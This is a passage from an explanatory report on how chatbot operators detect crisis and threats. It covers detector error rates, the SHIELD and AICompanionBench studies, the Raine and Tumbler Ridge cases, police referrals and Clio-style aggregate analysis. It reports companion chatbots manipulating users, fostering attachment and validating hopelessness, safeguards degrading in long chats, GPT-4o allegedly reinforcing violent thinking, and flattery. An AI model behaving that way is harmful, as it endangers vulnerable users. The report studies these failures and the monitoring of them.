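| 0.9 | 40 | 5 | 89% |

The best threshold for raising an alarm depends on what the system does after the alarm. If a correct alarm prevents harm B, a false alarm causes harm C, and the score is a true probability p, then raising an alarm is worthwhile when p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C ÷ (B + C). If missing a crisis is 99 times as bad as showing someone an unnecessary helpline number, the threshold should be 1%. If a false alarm sends the police to someone's home, C is much larger and the threshold should be higher. In practice, a score of 0.5 doesn't always mean that half of such messages are real cases, so the operator has to check the scores against labelled chats before using this formula.

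Claude's crisis banner causes little inconvenience when it appears unnecessarily. A classifier on Claude.ai scans active conversations, and when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner offers local helplines. According to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, the user may also see a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through such moments. Anthropic deliberately shows the banner to people who are writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help a friend. Most of them are probably in no danger, but they can ignore it. Including these people would be hard to justify if the system alerted a relative instead of showing a banner.

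### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show three kinds of distress. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
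|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a yearly total either, because the same person may be in crisis for months. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

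OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as it refined its definitions and methods. Even a small error rate can greatly change such estimates. Suppose a detector catches 90% of true cases and flags 0.15% of the 800 million users. If it raises no false alarms, the real number of cases is about 1.3 million, or 0.17% of users. If it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless users, the real number is about 445,000, and two thirds of the flagged users are harmless. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but it did not publish the error rates with its estimates.

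The estimates also leave out people who are suicidal but don't mention it to ChatGPT. Experts can disagree about how a chatbot should respond. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether the model's replies to distressed users were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Operators often use human judgements to train and test detectors, so some of this disagreement carries over into the scores.

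### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service has 1 billion users and 0.15% of them are in crisis, as in OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning. Assume, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of these 1.5 million people and wrongly marks 1% of everyone else. It raises 1.35 million true alarms and about 10 million false ones. With a base rate b, a recall r and a false-positive rate f, the general formula is:

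precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The table compares this detector with one that looks for 100 people planning an attack. The second detector's false-positive rate, also an assumption, is 100 times lower.

| | People in crisis | People planning an attack |
|---|---|---|
| True cases among 1 billion users | 1.5 million | 100 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| True alarms | 1.35 million | 90 |
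| False alarms | About 10 million | About 100,000 |
| Precision | About 12% | About 0.09% |
| Missed cases | 150,000 | 10 |

The second detector flags about 1,100 harmless people for every attacker it finds. Reducing false positives improves precision far more than catching more cases does. If the crisis detector caught all 1.5 million people, its precision would rise only from 12% to 13%. If it instead cut its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, its precision would rise to 57%.

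This is why operators add a second stage. Suppose the judge reviews all the crisis alarms, keeps 90% of the true ones and dismisses 90% of the false ones. That leaves about 1.2 million true alarms and 1 million false ones, so precision is now 55%. But the judge has dismissed true alarms about 135,000 people in crisis, and the two stages together miss 285,000 people. A judge with the same error rates would reduce the 100,000 false alarms about attackers to 10,000, which would remain alongside 81 real cases.

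The task will probably be harder for real judges than this, because the false alarms that reach them are those that most resemble true cases. For example, both stages may wrongly flag a novelist's murder scene.

OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

### Detectors tested on companion chats

Companies publish little about how well their live detectors work, so research systems are a better source of information about detection errors. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, built SHIELD, a language model that supervises another chatbot. It looks for chatbot behaviour that ordinary filters tend to miss, such as encouraging over-attachment, manipulating users into staying or discouraging them from seeing friends. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the reply.

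The researchers wrote 100 prompts, sent each to five chatbots and had one of them, who had worked as a psychotherapist, label the resulting conversations. SHIELD caught 38 of the 64 inappropriate conversations (59%) and wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 appropriate ones, so 63% of its flags were correct. About 13% of the test conversations were inappropriate. If the share were 1% in real use and the error rates stayed the same, only about 11% of flags would be correct.

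The researchers could adjust SHIELD by rewriting its instructions. With detailed definitions of each problem, SHIELD missed inappropriate content in 5.2% of conversations and intervened wrongly in 4.6%. When the instructions only named the problems, wrong interventions fell to 2.4%, but missed content rose to 9.0%. Moving a threshold involves the same trade-off. When the researchers ran SHIELD on Llama Guard 4, a model made for safety classification, it caught nothing. A model trained to find overtly unsafe content may not recognise a reply that is merely possessive.

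Real conversations with companion chatbots are a harder test. For *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) collected 43,851 excerpts from Replika chats that users had posted on Reddit. They used six models to find potentially unsafe excerpts, then labelled 2,123 by hand, using eight categories of harm and one for harmless chats. Twenty models then judged the same excerpts.

The best model, GPT-4o, chose the right category about 86% of the time, and the worst, Llama 3 8B, did so 26% of the time. Larger models were generally more accurate, but turning on step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. False-positive rates varied even more than accuracy.

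| Model | Harmless chats marked as harmful |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 90% |

Role-play caused some of the mistakes. In one harmless excerpt, the user and the Replika were acting out an abduction, and some models classed it as physical aggression. Even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table would wrongly flag 3 million of every 100 million harmless chats.

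All 20 models did poorly on manipulation. When they put a conversation in that category, they were right at most 75% of the time. For self-harm and suicide, this rate, called precision, was below 80% for 17 of the models.

Sixteen models also had a precision below 80% when they judged a chat harmless, meaning that more than a fifth of the chats they cleared were harmful. Ren and colleagues treat this as a sign of too many false alarms, but it shows that the models missed harmful chats. Mistral Medium 3 had 100% precision on this measure because it cleared so few chats.

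These figures may not match performance on ordinary traffic. Reddit users choose which chats to post, and the researchers deliberately included many on which the first six models disagreed. But the annotator revised the labels after seeing the models' answers, which could make the models look more accurate. The figures also depend on the definition of harm. The instructions count sexual conversations that the user enjoys as "sexual behavior", so a model could be right by this standard and still flag a chat that no user would complain about.

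### Harm that builds up slowly

SHIELD's test used single exchanges, and the Reddit excerpts averaged seven messages, so neither would reveal a problem that takes weeks to develop. If a system raises an alarm at a risk score of 0.9 and a user sends one despairing message every night, each scoring 0.4, no message would trigger an alarm, even though after a month the pattern would be obvious to anyone who read them all.

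The chatbot's replies can also seem harmless if the detector analyses them without the user's messages. For example, "I'm proud of you" is a dangerous reply to someone who has stopped eating. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had a language model play nine vulnerable users and talk to Replika. The main emotions in Replika's 1,674 replies were curiosity and caring, yet 15.2% of the replies were harmful, often because they mirrored or normalised something dangerous that the user had just written. In one set of scenarios about eating disorders, 62.5% were harmful.

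Longer tests show how such replies accumulate. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a language model played people with suicidal thoughts or plans in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A second model counted harmful behaviours, such as validating hopelessness or taking the place of human contact. The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 instances per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general assistants. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 2.1 and 1.4, but nearly half of their conversations contained at least one. Six experts reviewed the definitions of these behaviours but not the second model's labels, so the exact counts are less certain than the large gap between products.

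OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that the model's own safeguards may also "degrade" during long exchanges, the Daily Journal reported. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. In Anthropic's tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that clearly showed risk, but in 86% of longer conversations. The test of longer conversations also used stricter criteria, such as whether Claude asked clarifying questions, so length may not explain the whole difference.

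Scoring a whole history instead of one message would catch more of these cases, but it also creates more chances for error. If each harmless chat has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a person who has 100 chats has a 63% chance of at least one. Requiring several alarms before acting helps if the errors are random, but not if the same harmless activity keeps causing them, such as a crime writer working on a novel every week.

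### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number flagged rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not stop any of the conversations, although ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text.

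If these figures are right, a badly chosen threshold cannot explain the lack of action, because even a 90% threshold would have produced 23 alarms. The weekly increase in flagged messages was a further warning, but an average over all messages could have hidden it. According to the complaint, traffic peaked at more than 650 messages a day, and at that rate 20 flagged messages a week would be less than 0.5% of the total.

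The lawyers also say the last photograph Raine uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, even though months of conversations had made its meaning clear. They cite OpenAI documentation that gives its moderation tool an accuracy of up to 99.8% for self-harm, but accuracy is a poor measure for something so rare. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, a tool that never flagged anything would classify 99.95% of messages correctly.

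OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also said he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the original complaint had quoted his chats selectively. The company gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

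OpenAI also listed "misuse" and "improper use" among the possible causes of the death, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. This treats a teenager in crisis as someone who broke the rules, though it may be a standard legal defence.

The 377 flags and the 100 referrals to help could both be accurate. If so, they suggest that OpenAI's systems often detected the danger and that repeating the same advice was not enough. The two sides disagree about what OpenAI should have done next. The complaint criticises a May 2024 instruction that told ChatGPT to give users who discuss suicide a space to feel heard, and never to "change or quit the conversation". Ending the chat could have stopped harmful replies, but it could also have made him feel rejected. Alerting his parents was another option, but OpenAI did not introduce parental alerts until September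 2025, five months after his death.

The figures remain allegations. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the case among several ChatGPT lawsuits to be handled together. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

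### Safety summaries

OpenAI has since tried to make ChatGPT give more weight to what a user wrote earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes new training for long chats and "safety summaries" that carry signs of risk from one chat to another. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that he wants to hurt a colleague. On Thursday, in a new chat, he asks how to find out where someone parks. A detector that reads only the second chat has no evidence of a threat. OpenAI's safety summaries are short factual notes that a specially trained model can write after a chat like the first one. ChatGPT can then use the note to refuse the later request or try to calm him down. OpenAI says it keeps these notes for a limited time, uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern,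 and does not use them to personalise ordinary replies.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations it had designed to resemble high-risk situations. The table shows the reported improvement in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long chat | 50% | 16% |
| Several chats, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

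These results are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting scores. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 40% to 60%, which would leave ChatGPT failing in two cases out of five. The tests measured ChatGPT's replies, so they also don't show how often the system writes a summary about someone who poses no risk.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistake in a summary can affect the user's later chats. If a summary attributes a fictional killer's plans to the novelist who invented him, ChatGPT may respond more cautiously to the novelist's questions about poisons or police procedure, and the novelist may not know why. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether users can see or correct the summaries, or how long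 it keeps them.

OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring for most users, but a test of everyday chats would probably include very few people with a mistaken summary, who are the most likely to notice a difference.

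## Human review and referrals to the police

When software flags a conversation as a possible threat, an employee of the operator may read it and decide whether to tell the police. Users don't see most of the software's mistakes, but a reviewer's mistake can send police to the home of someone harmless or leave a victim without warning.

### What reviewers see and can do

At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged messages along with the rest of the conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They need this context because "I'm going to kill him" could come from a film script, an argument or a real plan. OpenAI says the staff work in secure systems with limited access to user information.

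The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it a low priority, act against the account or ask for a closer look. If the user has done something that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately, along with any others the same person has. The user can appeal. Most enforcement, from warnings to bans, involves only the company and the user. A small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria and may notify the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

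Banning a user without referring them to the police stops them from using ChatGPT to prepare an attack, but it doesn't protect a possible victim. Like pausing an account, it also prevents OpenAI from seeing any later warning signs.

In August 2025, OpenAI described its reviewers as a "small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the team cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. One reviewer, whom the article calls Sarah, felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

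Suppose ten reviewers each read 50 conversations a day, and the software sends the team 600. The backlog grows by 100 a day, and after a month there are 3,000 unread conversations, or six days' work. If the team reads them in order of arrival, a threat to attack someone tomorrow would wait six days. Reading the highest scores first helps only if the software is good at ranking danger. The company can also raise the threshold for sending cases to the team, but then nobody reads the borderline ones, where human judgement is most useful. Hiring more reviewers avoids both problems, but more people then read private conversations.

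The company's priorities also affect what reviewers look for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's investigators once concentrated on fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Cox (2026), drawing on leaked documents, reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that other people read ChatGPT conversations to improve the models.

OpenAI plans to encrypt messages so that even the company cannot normally read them. It says automated systems would then look for danger, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small, highly vetted team.

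### The threshold for calling the police

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to contact the police without a court order, but their published thresholds differ.

| Company | Where the wording appears | Harm that can justify disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 post | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" |
| OpenAI | April 2026 post | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
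| Anthropic | Policy on government requests | An emergency that may cause "imminent physical harm or death" |
| Anthropic | Privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026 | "serious harm to any person or to property" |

OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it "may" refer such cases to the police. By April 2026, it said that it does notify them. Both posts use the word "imminent", so the threshold seems to have changed only slightly. The larger change is that OpenAI's reviewers can now find a credible and imminent risk even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. This makes sense because people writing to a chatbot are not trying to give investigators a complete account, but it also gives reviewers more room to act on a hunch.

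OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Its April 2026 post also describes police referrals only for harm to others.

Anthropic's privacy policy is broader than OpenAI's wording because it covers property and does not require the harm to be imminent. Its policy on government requests is narrower, but that policy mainly covers how the company responds when the authorities ask for data. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) complains that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or what separates cases that go to the police from those that do not.

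### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The Next Web (2026) adds that the employees saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because its leaders concluded that the case did not meet the threshold for a referral.

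On 10 February 2026, the user, who was 18, killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to a local secondary school, where she killed five students and an education assistant before killing herself. At least 25 other people were wounded. OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and told the police about it.

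On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that, under its newer criteria, the company would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically check the thresholds of its automated systems. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the community to apologise for not alerting the police.

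The lawsuits began the same month. Victims and their families filed seven in the federal court in San Francisco, according to a newspaper column by the South Korean lawyer 정 (2026). Another 30 followed in September, including claims by students and school staff for the psychological harm of living through the attack. On 21 September, the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman. It wants them to pay the province's recovery costs, and it wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

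| | What OpenAI admits | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | Its software flagged the account and its staff reviewed it | Safety staff recommended calling the police |
| The decision | It banned the account without calling the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning | The company's leaders rejected the recommendation |
| The second account | It found this account only after the attack | It did not block the user permanently, so she kept using ChatGPT |
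| The chatbot | No fault | GPT-4o accepted and reinforced her violent thinking |

The Wall Street Journal's reporting supports the allegation that some staff wanted to call the police, but British Columbia's complaint relies partly on that reporting, so the two are not independent. The complaint also cites whistleblowers, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved in the decision. As 정 points out, nobody has yet proved in court how specific the conversations were, who decided not to refer them, or whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings. Altman's apology does not settle these questions.

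O'Leary's letter dates the work with experts on the new criteria to "several months ago", which would put it before the attack. If OpenAI had then applied those criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence, it might have referred this one in time. The letter doesn't mention such a review. An operator that lowers its threshold for referral should apply the new one to recent cases as well as future ones, at least where it still has the conversations.

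### Two hundred referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the more flexible criteria led to more referrals or better ones.

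OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as examples. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held him for 54 days, and he left custody on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

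The farmer may have been a real danger to the child, but his lawyer denies that he is guilty. The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had suggested an idea or whether the farmer was using it to write a story. Judging by the dates, he was arrested around 20 June, so this referral cannot be one of the 200.

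Referrals are different from government requests, in which the authorities approach the company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data between January and June 2026. If the third quarter was typical, OpenAI volunteers information about possible violence far more often than it receives emergency requests. OpenAI also made 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation in the same six months, but the law requires companies to make these reports, which go to a US clearing house.

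OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The company says it will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country, the number of bans or its error rates. The most useful figures would be how often the police found a real threat after a referral, how often they found none, and how many people went on to attack someone after reviewers had decided not to refer them, as happened in the Tumbler Ridge case.

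### Threats typed to Claude

Anthropic publishes a report on government requests, but it leaves out referrals the company makes on its own initiative, according to Tom's Hardware, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). The report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from the police.

Local journalists have found some of Anthropic's referrals in police records. The company reported threats against its staff and offices to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (Focal News, 2026). In five of these cases, the user had written to Claude or to Anthropic's customer support chat. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case in Florida, and *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean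 police* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes one in South Korea.

| Threat | When, in 2026 | What Anthropic did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| To come to the office with a pistol, after a dispute over a refund | June | Told San Francisco police | The man, who lives in Oklahoma, still uses Claude |
| To bomb the San Francisco office that afternoon | 29 July | Told San Francisco police the next day | Not known whether anyone was arrested |
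| To shoot Anthropic's chief executive | A Friday in August | Told San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned the account | The user said he was joking, and had not been arrested by 4 September |
| To "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office | 26–27 September | Told law enforcement | Deputies arrested the user, who faces a felony charge |
| To blow up Anthropic's headquarters | 24 November | Told the FBI | South Korean police visited the user on 2 December and found nothing dangerous |

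Anthropic's referral about the bomb could not have prevented an explosion that afternoon, because it came a day later. The response to the threat against the chief executive was delayed over a weekend. A company that contacts the police about imminent dangers needs reviewers who can do so within hours, including at night and at weekends.

Some of the referrals also do not seem to have involved emergencies. The Anthropic analyst who reported the bomb threat told the police that he did not find it credible. In the August case, the employee said he was not worried for his own safety but wanted the incident documented. In all five cases involving written messages to the company, Anthropic gave the San Francisco police identifying details about the user, such as a name, phone number or billing address.

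Most companies would tell the police about a threat to kill their staff, and Anthropic had reason to be worried. Days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed. The man in Oklahoma told the San Francisco Standard that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do". But the company was the potential victim, and it also decided whether to disclose a customer's data. It keeps track of people who worry it, too, through what The American Prospect quotes it as calling a "person-of-interest process" for spotting escalation over time. Someone outside the security team could make the decision in such cases, or at least review it afterwards.

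The police do not always receive the evidence they need to check the company's judgement. In the August case, Anthropic identified the user but refused to show officers his messages, citing internal policy, according to The American Prospect. Withholding the messages protects some of the user's privacy, but it can also work against him, because officers who have only the company's description of a threat can't see for themselves that it was a joke. A short extract that included the chatbot's replies would be fairer to the user and more useful to the police.

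In the Florida case, the woman wrote at 5.10 a.m. that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and shortly after 1 a.m. the next night that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. She told them she uses AI like a "diary". Dellinger (2026) reported in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* that the charge carries up to 15 years in prison. A threat followed by news of a gun is about as clear a warning as a reviewer is likely to get, and ignoring it would be hard to defend. But she may have been venting to a machine and never expected anyone else to read the messages.

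### A duty to warn

People who want operators to refer more cases often compare operators to therapists. In 1969, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In 1976, the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them or calling the police.

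The reasoning partly applies to a chatbot company. If only the company knows about a threat, nobody else can give a warning, and a victim's life matters more than the privacy of the person making the threat. The argument is hard to dismiss because, in the Tumbler Ridge case, some of the people who read the conversations thought they should call the police.

But a therapist knows the patient, can ask what they meant, and will often see them again, while OpenAI's reviewers have to judge a stranger from text. The therapist in the Tarasoff case could also have identified the victim, whereas OpenAI's criteria no longer require the user to mention a target. When there is nobody in particular to warn, the company's main option is to call the police, who may question a dangerous person and then release them, as happened in the Tarasoff case.

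Would-be attackers are so rare that even a very accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms about them. Careful reviewers will remove most of the false alarms, but the ones they miss can do serious harm. An innocent user may lose a job or spend weeks in custody. Armed officers who expect a gunman may hurt someone who is confused or frightened. In the South Korean case, the police kept a special operations unit on standby during the visit to a man who said he had sworn at a chatbot as a joke. The company may also identify the wrong person, since the billing address belongs to whoever pays for the account, and a son or flatmate may have typed the message.

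Referrals may also deter people from confiding in the chatbot, just as parental alerts may deter teenagers. Someone who is ashamed of having violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before telling a doctor, and a good reply could calm them down or persuade them to get help. If they keep quiet for fear of the police, the operator loses the warning and the chance to help. OpenAI's decision not to refer self-harm cases fits this argument. The argument is weaker when someone else's life is at risk, but it still applies. OpenAI could estimate how many people stop talking by checking whether users wrote less about violent feelings after the publicity over Tumbler Ridge.

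It seems right to require operators to act on specific and credible threats, but not to report every alarming conversation. A company penalized for each attack it failed to report, but not for mistaken referrals, would send the police far too many names. Operators also need an option between a ban and a call to the police. If a user is fixated on violence but has no apparent plan, the operator could refer them to a local mental health crisis team, where one exists, or have a trained employee message them to ask what they meant.

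### Whether looking creates liability

Some lawyers worry that monitoring makes an operator easier to sue. According to 정, once a company uses software and staff to search for dangerous conversations, a court may see it as controlling the danger and hold it to a higher standard than a company that never looked. If this is right, companies could reduce their legal risk by not monitoring, even though that would be more dangerous for the public.

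The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits support part of the claim. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent because it detected the danger and did not report it. They could hardly have made this argument against a company that had detected nothing. They also have evidence from OpenAI's internal debate about the account, which would not have taken place at a company without reviewers.

But the plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it accepted and reinforced violent thinking. That claim does not depend on whether anyone at OpenAI read the conversations, so a company that chose not to review conversations could face it too. Its lawyers would then have to explain why it ignored a known risk on a service used by hundreds of millions of people.

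Monitoring can also prevent some of the attacks that lead to lawsuits. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator that does not monitor would face ten attacks by its users, each leading to a product claim that costs it $3 million on average, for a total of $30 million. Monitoring prevents four of the attacks, but each of the other six now also brings a claim for failing to report. If this second claim costs $1 million on average, the total falls to $24 million, but if it costs $3 million, the total rises to $36 million. Monitoring therefore reduces the company's liability only if the second claim averages less than $2 million. Lawsuits from people the company wrongly reported would lower that threshold, and successful claims against companies for failing to monitor would raise it.

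The claim that reviewing conversations increases liability is therefore plausible but will remain unproven until courts decide cases such as Tumbler Ridge. They will have to decide whether OpenAI's threshold for reporting was as strict as the law requires, because a company can have a legal duty to report a case that falls below its internal threshold. The answer may also vary by country. In South Korea, according to 정, no statute requires a private platform to report plans for ordinary violent crime, and a company that voluntarily discloses a user's conversations may have to defend itself under privacy law.

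정 recommends that a company that monitors conversations decide in advance who can refer a user to the police and how to judge whether a threat is specific, has a target and is imminent. The company should also keep a tamper-proof record of each decision. Such a record could help plaintiffs if reviewers ignored their own criteria, but it could also protect a company whose careful decision turned out to be wrong. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the plaintiffs are already demanding the conversations and OpenAI's internal documents about how to handle them.

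## Finding misbehaviour in usage patterns without reading chats

Human reviewers investigate one account at a time, but if an update makes the model behave badly, the same fault can appear in thousands of unrelated chats. The operator may be able to spot it through aggregate analysis, which means studying patterns across many chats and reporting results only for groups.

### Counting stops, retries and reports

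The simplest patterns come from user controls. An app can log each time someone presses stop, regenerates a reply, sends a report or abandons a chat, and the operator can count these events without reading any chats.

Suppose users normally send 50 reports per million chats. In the week after an update, the service handles 2 million chats, so the operator expects 100 reports. If users report independently of each other, the weekly total follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the average, or 10 here, so most weeks should have between 80 and 120 reports. A total of 140 is four standard deviations above the average, and a total at least that high would occur by chance in about one week in 11,000.

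A daily count of 140 against an average of 100 is a strong signal if the operator is watching only one count, but it is probably watching many. Tracking four controls in 50 countries produces 200 counts a day. If each averages 100, an alarm set at 120 will go off by chance five or six times a day, and one set at 140 about once every two months. Real counts also vary more than the Poisson model predicts, because one angry user may send ten reports and a Reddit post may prompt hundreds. The operator should therefore measure the usual variation from past weeks. If the standard deviation is 25, a count of 140 is not unusual.

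Even a real rise in a count may have nothing to do with the model's behaviour. Reports, for example, may increase because the app made the report button easier to find, a news story told people about it, or the start of the school year brought in younger users.

| What rises | Possible misbehaviour | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Replies upset people | Replies are longer, and users have read enough |
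| Regenerated replies | Replies are wrong, hostile or needless refusals | Users want several versions of a picture or slogan |
| Reports | Replies are harmful | The report button is easier to find |
| Abandoned chats | Replies frighten or frustrate people | The first answer is good enough |

The best way to separate these causes is to give the update to a random half of users. Suppose each half has 2 million chats, and users send 100 reports about the old version and 140 about the new one. A news story would affect both halves equally, so the difference points to the update. But the comparison is less sensitive because chance affects both counts. The standard deviation of the difference is √(100 + 140), or about 15.5, so a gap of 40 is only 2.6 standard deviations and would occur by chance about once in 100 comparisons. Running the trial for longer could give a clearer answer.

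No operator seems to publish how often users press stop or abandon a chat. The closest thing to a public count of retries is in Google's *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), which studied 2.1 million Gemini chats in which people made or edited images. One of the 21 features it measured was the "full reprompt", where a user discards a picture and starts again with nearly the same request.

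More retries do not always mean a worse model. Anthropic reports that a Stanford University team studying Claude chats found friction was common but often productive, because a failed attempt can show people what they left unclear. A fault that users enjoy, like the flattery in the GPT-4o update, may not raise any of these counts. To find out what has changed, the operator needs some information about what the chats contain.

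### How Clio groups chats

Anthropic introduced a tool for this in December 2024, called Clio, and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. It groups similar chats and describes each group, so that analysts do not have to know in advance what they are looking for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out how it works:

1. Clio takes a random sample of chats. A small model reads each one and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Each answer is a "facet". The model may write at most two sentences, and its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Ordinary software works out simpler facets, such as the number of turns.
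2. A second model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups, or clusters. It places a chosen number of centre points among them, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats until the groups settle.
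4. A larger model reads a sample of 50 summaries from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that set the cluster apart from its neighbours.
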